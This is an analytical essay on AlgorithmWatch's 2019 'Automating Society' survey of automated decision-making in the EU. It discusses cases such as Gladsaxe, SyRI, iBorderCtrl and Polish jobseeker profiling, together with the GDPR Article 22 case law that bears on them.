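# AlgorithmWatch's 2019 report "Automating Society: Taking Stock of Automated Decision-Making in the EU"

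## What the report is and why it speaks of automated decisions instead of AI

AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society* (2019) surveys automated decision-making in the European Union and twelve then-member countries: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of automatically executed decision models to make, prepare or carry out decisions about people. A tax office uses ADM when its computers assess returns without a clerk, as does a bank when a score determines who gets credit. The report opens with ten recommendations and has a chapter on the EU institutions and one on each country.

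AlgorithmWatch and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published *Automating Society* (Spielkamp, 2019) together. The foundation's catalogue lists it as a free, 146-page report published on 29 January 2019. On the web edition, *Automating Society 2019* (AlgorithmWatch, 2019), AlgorithmWatch called it the first comprehensive study of the state of automated decision-making (ADM) in Europe.

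### Authors, money and aims

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit organisation in Berlin, funded by private foundations and individual donors, that studies algorithmic decisions and campaigns on them. Matthias Spielkamp, a journalist who co-founded and directs the organisation, edited the report. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, which Reinhard Mohn set up in 1977, holds the majority of shares in the media company Bertelsmann. The foundation ran a project on the "Ethics of Algorithms" from 2017 to 2022. A grant from the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropic network, covered part of the research and publication costs.

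Spielkamp signed the introduction with Ralph Müller-Eiselt, a director at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, and Brigitte Alfter, a Danish-German journalist who coordinated the contributors and wrote the Danish chapter. The introduction's views on terminology and the merits of automation are therefore not AlgorithmWatch's alone.

"Automating Society" had four goals. The first was to show that automated decision-making systems were already in use all over the EU. Until then the debate had drawn on American cases, such as risk scores that influence who gets parole, teachers who lost their jobs over computed performance scores, and car insurers that charged people in minority neighbourhoods more for the same risk. The second was to inform policy makers in Brussels, in one language, about the discussions taking place in the member states' own languages. The third was to form the core of a network of journalists,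 academics and lawyers to keep studying the subject. The fourth was to make recommendations based on the findings.

The gap behind the first two goals was real. Three weeks after AlgorithmWatch's report came out, van Wijnen's (2019) article *Computer doet niet aan gelijke behandeling van mensen*, in the Dutch daily Het Financieele Dagblad, quoted the law professor Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who had written a report on algorithmic discrimination for the Council of Europe. Nearly all of his examples came from the United States, which he found striking. Part of his explanation was that he reads English but not Romanian, so he hears about events in America sooner than events in Romania. He also wondered whether Europeans pay too little attention to discrimination.

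Contributors put the same four questions to every country:

- How do the government, parliament and civil society discuss automated decisions?
- What regulatory proposals exist, including codes of conduct and technical standards as well as laws?
- Which bodies and mechanisms oversee such systems?
- Which systems are already in use, in the public sector or in private companies?

Only the last of these questions, covered in the chapters under the heading "ADM in Action", is about systems. The rest concern debate and institutions, and much of the material on them consists of national AI and digital strategies that barely cover automated decisions. Alfter, for instance, included Denmark's strategy for digital growth but noted that it does not explicitly mention ADM.

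### The case against the term "AI"

By 2018 most governments had settled on the term "artificial intelligence", but Alfter, Müller-Eiselt and Spielkamp avoided it for three reasons. First, the term has no clear definition and covers a wide range of disputed ideas, which makes it a poor basis for deciding what to regulate. Second, the word "intelligence" suggests human-like autonomy and intention, which they held nobody should ascribe to a machine procedure. Readers who imagine a machine with a will of its own may blame the machine and overlook the office that bought it. Third, a simple rule-based scoring procedure can seriously harm a person, even though it would not count as AI under most definitions.

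The last reason has the best evidence, some of it from the survey itself. In July 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a thinly populated part of Finland, a loan to buy building materials online. He had no record of missed payments, and the company had not looked into his income. An outside scoring service had given him points for his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In April 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled that this was unlawful discrimination and banned the practice, backing the ban with a conditional fine of €100,000. A table of points can produce this kind of discrimination, and a law that applied only to "intelligent" systems could easily fail to cover it.

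The introduction illustrates the same point with an older example, the flight reservation system SABRE, which IBM began developing for American Airlines in 1957. By 1983 many other airlines used it too, and the president of American Airlines, Robert Crandall, had to answer accusations in the US Congress that the system favoured the company's own flights. Crandall did not deny it, and told the hearing that displaying those flights first was the competitive reason for having built the system. The harm came from the order in which the system listed flights, and the United States was able to regulate that without defining intelligence. A 1984 rule required reservation systems to disclose, to anyone who asked, the criteria they used to order flights and the weight of each criterion.

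### Testing the definition

The three authors explain why they drop "AI" more clearly than they define its replacement, automated decision-making (ADM). AlgorithmWatch and its partner define an ADM system as one in which someone delegates a decision, partly or completely, to another person or a company, who then uses an automatically executed decision model to perform an action. The next sentence contradicts this by locating the problem in a delegation "not of the decision itself, but of the execution" to a data-driven system.

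The wording makes sense if it is read as describing two steps. A ministry gives a task to an agency or a contractor, which then uses a computer to carry it out, while people still write the rule. Danish student grants, which hardly anyone in Denmark objects to, fit this reading well. The law sets out who qualifies, and the computer combines the student's application with proof of admission to a course before the money is paid out.

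Other systems fit the definition badly. An authority that writes and runs its own software has delegated nothing to another person or company. If a model has learned its weights from past data, nobody decided in advance how much each characteristic should count, and describing its output as merely carrying out a human decision hides what critics want to examine. Decision support is even harder to place, because the definition expressly includes it, but a program that only gives an official a score influences the person who carries out the decision and does not carry it out itself.

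*Automating Society* also uses the word "system" to cover more than technology. An ADM system includes the decision model, the code that implements it, the data, and the whole political and economic setting of its use. For SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, this definition means asking about the legality and bias of the data and also why the government wanted the system. Budget cuts might have left too few caseworkers, or ministers might have meant to put pressure on the poor. These motives are worth asking about, and a purely technical audit would never address them. But if the political setting is part of the system, it becomes hard to say where one system stops and the next begins, or how many a country has.

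To keep the subject manageable, "Automating Society" limits its survey to systems that affect justice, equality, participation and public welfare, "either directly or indirectly". The word "indirectly" makes this limit very broad. France's automated processing of traffic offences clearly belongs in the survey, since a speeding fine is a decision about a person. The British chapter includes systems much further removed from such decisions. For that chapter, the data journalist Tom Wills searched the EU's public procurement notices for 2018 and compiled a table of fourteen British entries. The table includes police and health systems, but also the control of a gas network, two water networks, rail traffic and hospital ventilators. Software that regulates the pressure in a gas main makes no decisions about people, yet the definition, taken literally, covers it. It would also cover the management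 of an electricity grid, which the introduction lists among the automated processes that everyone enjoys.

Wills searched for "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". This search would have missed any notice that described a simple scoring system without using these terms, despite the introduction's warning not to overlook such systems. Wills presented the table as a snapshot and did not claim that it was representative.

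ADM is still the better term for the purpose because it directs attention to an act with consequences and to whoever ordered it, rather than to a technique, as "AI" does. But the most important qualifier is that the decisions are "about people", and the report's definition omits it.

### "It depends": the case of DigitalMinds

Automating Society answers the question of whether automation is bad with "It depends." The report welcomes spam filters, spreadsheets and search engines, but uses SABRE to show how a system that began as a convenience can become a way to skew a market. Its three authors concede that their answer will disappoint anyone who has to decide on new laws, supervisory bodies or research funding, but they call it the only honest one. The answer is useful only once someone explains what the judgement depends on, and for this they turned to a Finnish start-up.

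Two psychologists founded DigitalMinds to provide what they called "third-generation" assessments of job applicants. In the Finnish chapter, Minna Ruckenstein and Julia Velkova described a service that drew on Twitter, Facebook, Gmail and Microsoft Office 365, measured things like how active people were online and how they reacted to posts and emails, and produced a personality profile for the employer. The company said it had between ten and twenty Finnish firms as clients. The report's opening describes applicants giving the employer their email user name and password, but in the Finnish chapter they logged in through Google or Microsoft and never disclosed their passwords directly to DigitalMinds. According to the company, practically nobody had ever declined.

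The obvious objection is that people who need the job are in no position to refuse, so their consent means little. Ruckenstein and Velkova added that people from disadvantaged groups may have good reasons to hide or invent an online personality, and that work emails can contain trade secrets. DigitalMinds said it was not responsible because it only automated the assessment and left the hiring decision to the employer.

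The introduction then changes the facts one at a time. If sound research supports the company's argument that emails give a truer picture than questionnaires, in which applicants tend to write what they think employers want to read, the employer has a respectable motive. The problem of consent remains, and it may even become more serious, because an accurate profile exposes more of a person than a bad one. If the software also processes the emails without storing them, and no human reads them, there is less danger of leaks and prying recruiters. But the employer still receives the profile, and the friends and relatives whose messages are in the inbox have agreed to nothing.

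An audit by a data protection authority or another trusted outsider checks the company's assurances but adds no protection of its own. In this case, such a check would have mattered more than the authors could have known.

Only the remaining assumption directly addresses the objection. It is that applicants receive an explanation of the process and the logic behind the profile, and may fill in the ordinary questionnaire instead. Even so, the choice is free only if refusing has no negative consequences, and an employer who can see which applicants withheld access to their email may draw conclusions from it. Uusi-Oukari (2023), in *Persoonallisuustestauksen oikeudelliset reunaehdot*, a Finnish thesis on the legal limits of personality testing, considers voluntariness the applicant's most important protection, but notes that declining a test can in practice mean dropping out of the selection.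 The thought experiment also seems less hypothetical given a 2004 Finnish statute on privacy in working life, which the thesis describes. The statute already required the applicant's consent, a real need for the test, a reliable method and a competent tester, so some of the imagined safeguards were close to the legal minimum.

Alfter, Müller-Eiselt and Spielkamp don't give their own verdict. This works well as an exercise for the reader but less well as guidance for a legislator, because it leaves out that some safeguards matter more than others. Without a real alternative, the other three safeguards don't address the original complaint.

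### What became of the complaint

When the report went to press, it stated that Finland's data protection ombudsman, Reijo Aarnio, would give an opinion within a couple of weeks. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist who had helped to edit the report, had reported the company to Aarnio in late 2018, according to AlgorithmWatch's later article *Controversial service that ranked job seekers based on personal emails folds*. The opinion was still pending in February 2019, when Aarnio told van Wijnen, who had asked about it, that the inspector on the case was thinking about the next step.

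In May 2019, while the case was still open, Aarnio told the Finnish public broadcaster Yle that he suspected a breach of the privacy statute, which requires information about applicants to come from the applicants themselves. He also doubted that a person in need of work could validly consent, and pointed out that the confidentiality of correspondence covers emails as well as letters. DigitalMinds discontinued the service shortly afterwards. Neither AlgorithmWatch nor Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi (2020), in the Finnish chapter of the next edition, *Automating Society Report 2020*, mention a formal ruling, so the case produced no precedent on whether an employer may ask for access to an applicant's inbox. Parviainen (2026), in *AI and Algorithmic Recruitment Systems under EU Law*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Turku, notes that nobody had yet comprehensively analysed how EU legislation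 protects applicants from the risks of such systems.

Yle's reporter, Virpi Hukkanen, also found that fewer than ten job seekers had let DigitalMinds analyse their social media posts, and one had let it analyse emails. None of these analyses had been part of an actual recruitment. Juho Toivola, one of the founders, now called the service a "proof of concept". The founders did have dozens of clients and had done thousands of assessments, but mostly with conventional tests. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi write that Toivola had mixed up the service and the conventional testing, intentionally or not.

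So the most alarming detail in the introduction, that candidates practically never refused, described almost no real cases. The report had attributed the claim to the company but had not checked it. Van Wijnen then repeated it to Dutch readers, and the Eticas Foundation included it in an entry on DigitalMinds in its register of algorithmic systems. The argument about consent still holds, since it does not depend on the number of customers. But the example served the report's first goal as proof that European employers were already reading applicants' emails, and it does not prove that.

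### The limits of the evidence

Each contributor had about five days for research and writing. According to the introduction, they therefore did no investigative work, filed no freedom of information requests, and had no time to press companies or authorities that refused to answer. DigitalMinds is an example of what could go wrong as a result. The contributors also had to rely on what other people had already uncovered. Alfter, for example, could describe the Danish police's order for a data system from the American company Palantir because journalists had obtained the documents in 2016. If a chapter has nothing on a field, that may be because no reporter had looked into it.

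The contributors usually kept doubtful examples in, arguing that borderline cases are worth knowing while everyone is still working out what the subject is. That is reasonable for a study its authors called explorative. But this policy and the wide definition make the catalogue unsuitable for counting systems or ranking countries by how far automation has gone. The report also covers a selection of twelve of the EU's 28 member states at the time. The editorial deadline was 30 November 2018, though Alfter added a note on events in December.

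The contributors were also supposed to leave out applications from outside the EU, so that the role of European companies would be clearer, but they did not always do so. The Danish chapter covers Palantir and IBM's Watson, which the Capital Region of Denmark planned to use in breast cancer screening at two hospitals. Even DigitalMinds, the introduction's main example, ran its personality analysis on IBM software, as Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi later reported. The exceptions improve the survey, because an account of Danish police software without Palantir would have been misleading. But when another chapter mentions no American products, readers cannot tell whether the country had none or the contributor followed the rule.

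The report includes AlgorithmWatch and the Bertelsmann Stiftung among the organisations it describes, and uses the first person plural for AlgorithmWatch, which was taking stock of a debate in which it took part. Kayser-Bril helped to edit the survey and reported one of the companies in it to a regulator. That is ordinary work for an advocacy group, but it is different from drawing a neutral sample.

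## What the survey found in public services

The table gives one public-sector example for the EU and for each of the twelve countries, as AlgorithmWatch described them at the end of 2018.

| Place | System or rule | What it did or was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU | ETIAS travel authorisation | Check visa-exempt travellers against EU databases and a watchlist before they set out (planned) |
| Belgium | VDAB, the Flemish employment service | Analyse jobseekers' clicks on its website to predict long-term unemployment |
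| Denmark | Udbetaling Danmark, the central benefits agency | Combine data from many authorities to choose which benefit cases to inspect |
| Finland | Kela, the national benefits agency | Add machine learning to the automated handling of about forty benefits (in preparation) |
| France | Parcoursup | Match school leavers with university places, with an exemption from the algorithm transparency law |
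| Germany | Mannheim's video surveillance | Scan camera images for movements such as hitting or falling and alert the police |
| Italy | ISA, a fiscal reliability index | Score taxpayers from 0 to 10 and spare those with high scores some inspections |
| Netherlands | Crime Anticipation System | Map where and when burglaries and street robberies are likely |
| Poland | System of Random Allocation of Cases | Assign court cases to judges once a day |
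| Slovenia | METIS | Search school grades and absences for pupils with learning problems |
| Spain | VeriPol | Estimate the probability that a complaint to the police is false |
| Sweden | Trelleborg's welfare system | Check benefit applications against other databases and issue decisions |
| United Kingdom | Police facial recognition | Compare the faces of passers-by with lists of wanted people |

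According to reframe[Tech], a project of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the full collection contains more than 60 case studies, some of them from private companies. The systems were at very different stages. Trelleborg's software was already issuing decisions, while METIS had stalled because schools needed written consent from parents. Of the five cases below, three affected large numbers of people, one got no further than a trial, and one became famous as a proposal.

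### Gladsaxe: points for families

In early 2018 the Danish newspaper Politiken reported that three municipalities, Gladsaxe, Guldborgsund and Ikast-Brande, had asked for an exemption from data protection rules. They wanted to identify children at risk because of their families' circumstances before the children showed any symptoms. Their method, named after Gladsaxe, a suburb of Copenhagen, was to combine data on each family and add up points for "risk indicators". Mental illness added 3,000 points, a missed doctor's appointment 1,000, unemployment 500 and a missed dentist's appointment 300. Divorce also raised the score.

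The sum is easy to follow, but the weights imply odd comparisons. Missing one doctor's appointment counted twice as much as being out of work. A family with an unemployed parent, one missed doctor's appointment and one missed dentist's appointment would have scored 1,800, while a family whose only indicator was a parent's mental illness would have scored 3,000. Such weights could be defended if they came from good data on which children later needed help. AlgorithmWatch mentions only that the authorities drew on earlier statistics. It doesn't give the score at which they would have stepped in or the expected number of false alarms. Both figures matter because, when serious neglect is rare, even a fairly accurate model can flag more families without a problem than with one.

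Danes joked that single parents had better not forget their dental appointments. The government still planned to extend the model nationwide as part of its "ghetto plan", which also included harsher punishments for crimes in certain neighbourhoods. In December 2018, a spokesman for the Liberal Alliance, one of the governing parties, told Politiken that the government had shelved the proposal. Alfter added this after the editorial deadline, but the summary at the front of the Danish chapter still presented the national system as a current plan. Denmark never introduced the system. The chapter is also unclear about whether the municipalities had scored any real families. It describes the model as "rolled out to all families with children", but also as an experiment for which the municipalities had requested permission.

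The Finnish city of Espoo was pursuing the same aim more cautiously. With the software company Tieto, it analysed anonymised records of 520,000 people and 37 million contacts with public services from 2002 to 2016, and found about 280 factors that could precede a need for child welfare services. Espoo also tested whether software could alert staff to individual families, but believed it needed ethical guidance before using such alerts.

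### Italy's teacher transfers

Italy's "Buona Scuola" school reform included an automated procedure for transferring teachers in the 2016/17 school year. HP Italia and Finmeccanica developed the software for €444,000. Each teacher had a score, based on factors such as work experience, and listed up to 15 preferred destinations. The program was supposed to start with the highest-scoring teacher, assign that teacher the best available choice, and move down the ranking.

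An Italian program that assigned teachers to posts processed their preferences without regard to their scores, though teachers with higher scores should have had priority. For example, if two teachers wanted the only vacancy in Bologna, it could go to the one with 40 points, while the one with 60 had to move somewhere she had never asked to go. An Italian union, which is an interested party, estimated that at least 5,000 teachers received wrong postings.

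In March 2017 the regional administrative court for Lazio ordered the education ministry to give a teachers' union access to the source code. Engineers from two universities in Rome examined the program and reported in June that it broke even basic rules of programming. They called it "pompous, redundant, and unmanageable", and found variable names and comments so obscure that they wondered whether someone had meant to prevent scrutiny. They were also suspicious because part of the program was in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960 that Fabio Chiusi, in AlgorithmWatch's Italian chapter, calls a business language rather than a government one. However, many public authorities still run COBOL programs, so its use is no sign of concealment.

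The later rulings went beyond this one program. In September 2018 the Lazio court held that software could not replace officials' own examination of each case. But in April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, welcomed automation for large, standardised procedures, provided that the people affected can learn the rule the program applies and that judges can review it. In December 2019 it added that an algorithm must not be the sole basis of a decision and must not discriminate. Teachers thus gained a right to see how a program had ranked them, although by then three school years had passed since the transfers.

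### SyRI and the judgment in The Hague

The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for people who might be receiving benefits unlawfully or evading taxes and contributions. It ran only at the request of a group of authorities, which could include municipalities, the tax office, the employee insurance agency and the immigration service. The operators combined these authorities' files, replaced names with codes, and compared the records with a risk model. If a record matched, they restored the name and reported the person as worth investigating. Being reported was not a finding of fraud, but nobody outside the government knew which indicators had led to it.

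When AlgorithmWatch published its survey, a coalition of civil rights groups had already sued the Dutch state over SyRI. The District Court of The Hague ruled in the coalition's favour on 5 February 2020. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against welfare fraud, but found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Because the state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, people could not find out how SyRI had assessed them, and the court could not verify the state's assurances that the system was harmless. The judges also saw a risk of discrimination, since the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

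The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The court had ruled that secrecy made it impossible to tell whether the risk model was inaccurate or had discriminated, which did not rule out a successor with better safeguards. The Dutch chapter had already mentioned one candidate, a bill on data processing by partnerships of public and private bodies. Critics later called the bill "Super SyRI", and parliament passed it in 2024.

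### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

From May 2014, Polish labour offices sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. An employee asked the jobseeker 24 questions and entered the answers into a program, which calculated the person's "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return" to it, and chose a category. The employee could change the result before approving it, but did so in less than 1% of cases, according to official data.

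The employees would also have changed few results if the program had usually been right, so that percentage does not prove that they approved them blindly. But it does show how little one learns from knowing that a person signs off on each decision. A better test would be to have experienced staff categorise the same people without seeing the program's choice, and then compare the results.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, obtained the questionnaire and the scoring rules in 2016 through a freedom of information request. That year the Commissioner for Human Rights brought the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, objecting that people had no way to contest their category and that the legal basis for collecting their data was inadequate. The commissioner did not challenge the automation itself. In 2018 the tribunal ruled that parliament had to regulate the profiling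 in a statute. Instead of proposing one, the government abolished the profiling in 2019.

The Flemish employment service was considering analysing jobseekers' behaviour on its website, partly to find out whether clicks could show who was not looking hard enough for work. Someone who seemed inactive would be invited to an interview and could then face a penalty. But clicks measure only the use of one website, so a person who looks for work through former colleagues, or who has poor internet access, could wrongly appear idle.

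### iBorderCtrl: what 75% accuracy means

iBorderCtrl was a research project funded by the EU, with trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers from outside the EU were to upload pictures of their documents at home and then answer questions from an animated border guard through a webcam. Software analysed "micro-gestures", tiny movements of the face, and estimated whether the person was lying. At the border, officials would compare the traveller's face with the passport and earlier photographs, and the system would recalculate a risk score before a human guard took over. Travellers suspected of lying would also have to provide fingerprints and images of the veins in their palms.

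The developers had tested the animated guard on 32 people, of whom 22 were men and only ten had an Asian or Arab background. Each person answered 13 questions, and the software judged individual answers correctly 75% of the time on average. AlgorithmWatch called this a potential error rate of 25%. That is correct for one answer, but the error rate for a traveller depends on how the system combines all 13 answers.

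Assume that the software judges each answer correctly with a probability of 0.75 and that its errors are independent of one another. If honest travellers pass only when the software judges all 13 answers correctly, their chance is:

0.75¹³ ≈ 0.024

Only about 2.4% of honest travellers would pass. If the majority of answers decides instead, the software misjudges a traveller only when it gets at least seven answers wrong. The probability of that is the sum, for k = 7 to 13, of:

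C(13, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75¹³⁻ᵏ

Here C(13, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are wrong. By coincidence the sum is also about 0.024, but here 2.4% is the share of travellers the software misjudges. A system with the same accuracy per question can therefore stop almost everyone or seem very reliable.

The second result is too optimistic, because errors within one interview are unlikely to be independent. A nervous person or a bad webcam could cause errors on many questions. If the software judged either all of a person's answers correctly or all of them incorrectly, a majority vote would not improve accuracy, and the software would misjudge 25% of travellers.

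Even an error rate of 2.4% would wrongly flag many people at a border, where most travellers are honest. If 1,000 out of 100,000 travellers lied, the majority rule would catch about 976 of them and also flag about 2,400 honest people, who would make up roughly seven in ten of those flagged. The test was also too small to establish the 75% figure precisely. If one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together, the evidence amounts to little more than 32 observations, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 percentage points.

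The developers replied to critics that no lie detector could be 100% accurate, that theirs was only one part of a weighted risk score, and that a human remained involved. This defence works only if the lie detector has little influence on the score, and in that case there is not much reason to make travellers sit through the interview.

A reporter from The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019. She answered 16 questions truthfully, and the software classified four of her answers as lies. The project ended that August, and the EU did not introduce the system at its borders. The project had acknowledged on its website that real checks could not rely on consent, as the trials did, and would need a legal basis that did not exist. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents. The EU's General Court granted him partial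 access in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed his appeal for more in 2023.

### Missing documentation and ignored rules

Denmark's tax authority, like Italy's education ministry, ran a program that outsiders could barely read. Denmark began work in 2005 on EFI, a common system for collecting debts to public authorities, and stopped it in 2015 after technical and legal faults had cost the public billions of kroner. The legal scholar Hanne Marie Motzfeldt found that errors in its data, design and programming had led the authorities to break the law. The IT supplier held much of the knowledge of how EFI worked, and the documentation was so poor that the tax authority did not understand its own system well enough.

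Poland's justice ministry explained how its program for assigning court cases worked, but refused in 2017 to release the source code. The minister compared the program to Themis, the blind goddess of justice. In mid-2018 the ministry admitted that the program gave some judges unequal shares of cases. Random assignment can produce unequal shares, but without the code, judges could not tell whether the cause was chance, a fault or interference.

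France had a law against this kind of secrecy. Since September 2017, authorities that use an algorithm to make a decision have had to disclose that they did so, and to release its rules on request. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council ruled that an authority may base a decision solely on an algorithm only if it can fully explain the algorithm to the person concerned. This rules out such decisions when, for instance, national security prevents a full explanation. AlgorithmWatch confuses the Council with the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court.

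Few authorities seem to have taken notice of the law. A year after it took effect, journalists looked for cases of an authority applying it and found none. *New report examines widespread deployment of automated decision making systems*, a notice by the civil liberties group Statewatch, highlighted the finding that none of three ministries that journalists reviewed had complied. The agency for automated traffic fines, which handled over 17 million offences a year from about 4,500 speed cameras, did not mention the law in its annual report or answer AlgorithmWatch's question about it.

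The French government wrote an exemption from disclosure rules into the law that created Parcoursup, the university admissions platform. It published the code that matched applicants with places, but not the code thought to help universities rank applicants. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council narrowed the exemption by requiring universities to publish their criteria after each admission round and disclose how far they had used algorithms.

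The Swedish municipality of Trelleborg automated welfare decisions before the law allowed municipalities to do so. Its software, listed as "Algot" by the Berlin digital conference re:publica in 2019, checked applications against tax data and then issued a decision. Trelleborg cut its caseworkers from eleven to three and was helping 14 other municipalities adopt the model. In one municipality, more than half the caseworkers left in protest. Since July 2018 Swedish law had allowed national agencies to automate decisions, but the law on municipalities still required a person to approve each one, so AlgorithmWatch described systems like Trelleborg's as illegal. Sweden changed the municipal law in 2022 to allow automated decisions.

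### Correction from outside

Journalists, unions, campaigners and judges were responsible for most of the corrections in these cases, and they had more success before a system was in use than afterwards. Press coverage helped to stop the Danish plan within a year, whereas Polish jobseekers were profiled for five years.

The survey probably makes such outside control look more effective than it was, because contributors had five days each and were most likely to find systems that had already drawn press coverage or a lawsuit. For example, the Dutch chapter covers SyRI but not the risk model that the Dutch tax administration used to select childcare benefit claims for checks. That model was part of a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

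### Success figures from the operators

Many of the favourable numbers in the survey came from the people who ran or built the systems. The chief of a police zone on the Belgian coast claimed that crime had fallen by 40% since his force began using predictive policing software in 2016. AlgorithmWatch reported his claim without comparing the zone with similar towns that had no such software or with the trend before 2016. The police also considered the forecasts most effective for burglary and vehicle theft, so a 40% fall in overall crime, if it happened, probably had other causes too. According to police data, the KeyCrime software reduced pharmacy robberies in Milan by 23%, but the survey again gave no comparison.

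The Spanish police put VeriPol's accuracy at 91%, about fifteen points above that of expert officers. The developers had tested the program on just over a thousand reports from 2015, which they had sorted into true and false. The accuracy figure depends on that sorting being correct, because if the police had wrongly dismissed a report as false, VeriPol would be counted as right for dismissing it too. The police stopped using VeriPol in 2024.

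The police allowed Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, to watch facial recognition in use at London's Notting Hill Carnival in 2017. By the group's account, the system wrongly matched about 35 people in one day. Officers dismissed most of these matches at a glance, but stopped around five people and made them prove who they were. The system made one correct match over the whole weekend, but the police list was out of date and that person was no longer wanted.

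## The ten recommendations and the arguments for them

AlgorithmWatch addressed its recommendations to lawmakers, governments, researchers, civil society groups and companies alike, and stated that their order has no significance. In plain words, they are:

- Concentrate on the systems that matter politically, above all those that predict how people will behave.
- Limit the debate about AI to current or imminent developments.
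- Judge an automated system as a whole, not just its technology.
- Teach citizens enough to assess the consequences of automation.
- Build up expertise inside public administration.
- Give civil society groups more money and a larger role.
- Make sure that oversight bodies exist and are competent.
- Help the member states that lag behind to catch up.
- Look beyond data protection law for ways to regulate.
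- Include civil liberties groups when setting criteria for design and audits.

The recommendation on politically relevant systems is limited to decisions about people, a condition missing from the definition of ADM. AlgorithmWatch argues that software that predicts crimes or the behaviour of children needs democratic control, while software that predicts when a yoghurt production line will need maintenance is little cause for concern.

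AlgorithmWatch deliberately left examples out of this chapter, except for a free Finnish online course on AI in which almost 100,000 Finns had enrolled. Readers therefore have to work out which of the surveyed systems supports which recommendation. It is easy to find a case for the recommendation on public expertise, since Denmark's tax authority did not understand its own debt collection program, but no case in the survey supports the recommendation about limiting the AI debate.

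### How far Article 22 reaches

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Kristina Penner, who wrote the EU chapter, the right applies only if the decision is fully automated, uses personal data, and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, as when a bank refuses credit or an authority refuses a benefit. Even then, an organisation may automate the decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

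Penner thought the article would very probably apply only "in the rarest of cases". It covered only fully automated decisions, so a company could avoid it by having an employee sign off on a program's recommendation, or by selling a score and leaving the decision to the buyer.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, defended itself in the second way. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this defence in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it, and banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

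The judges wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank counted as making a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it either, because it generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which organisations must obey even if nobody invokes it.

The ruling disproves Penner's forecast for scores that other people follow almost automatically. It does not settle how often a bank or an official must depart from a score before they no longer rely on it "strongly". Poland's profiling of the unemployed would have been a good test, because staff changed fewer than 1% of the program's results. But there the program and the employee belonged to the same labour office, while the Court's reasoning concerned an agency, a bank and an applicant. Hamburg's data protection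 commissioner read the judgment broadly and applied it to AI systems that prepare decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

Penner also described a dispute over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice settled it in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to the customer's data. Providing a complicated formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. An agency that invokes trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. This right applies to decisions covered by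 Article 22, so its reach depends on how broadly courts read SCHUFA.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The change would have let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, and EDRi (2026), an association of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission was abandoning the general ban. By March 2026 the member states seemed to have dropped the change from their draft (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

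The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers personal data, AI training and cookies, but mentions no change to Article 22. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position, and the GDPR changes were still proposals in mid-November, when Turki (2026) wrote about them in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. Until the EU adopts a different text, Article 22 applies as the Court interpreted it.

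### Predictive policing and harm to neighbourhoods

Article 22 of the GDPR, however broadly judges read it, does not cover AlgorithmWatch's main counterexample, which is software that forecasts burglaries from the number of past burglaries in each neighbourhood. The police use the forecasts to send more patrols to some streets, and residents there face more stops and questions. The GDPR does not apply because the software has made no decision about any individual resident and has processed no personal data.

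This reasoning is incomplete, because the GDPR does not cover police work against crime. A separate 2016 directive, described in Penner's chapter, covers it. That directive has its own restriction on automated decisions, but like the GDPR it protects only personal data, so the conclusion is still correct.

Over-policing can also reinforce itself. Suppose people commit 100 drug offences a month in each of two neighbourhoods, and the police discover 10% of them with normal patrols and 20% with double patrols. If one neighbourhood gets double patrols, the police record 20 offences there and 10 in the other. Software that learns from these records will recommend keeping the extra patrols where they are, although both neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug crime. The effect should be weaker for burglary, which the Dutch Crime Anticipation System forecasts along with street robbery, because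 victims usually report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby.

AlgorithmWatch went too far in adding that anti-discrimination laws "are of no help either" because no individual suffers discrimination. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled on CHEZ, an electricity company that had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, and at a normal height elsewhere. The complaint came from a shopkeeper who was not Roma. The Court held that treating a whole neighbourhood this way can be ethnic discrimination, and that the ban protects everyone harmed by such discrimination. However, the directive in that case covers areas such as work, education and services, and does not mention policing, so the gap AlgorithmWatch found is real but narrower than it suggested.

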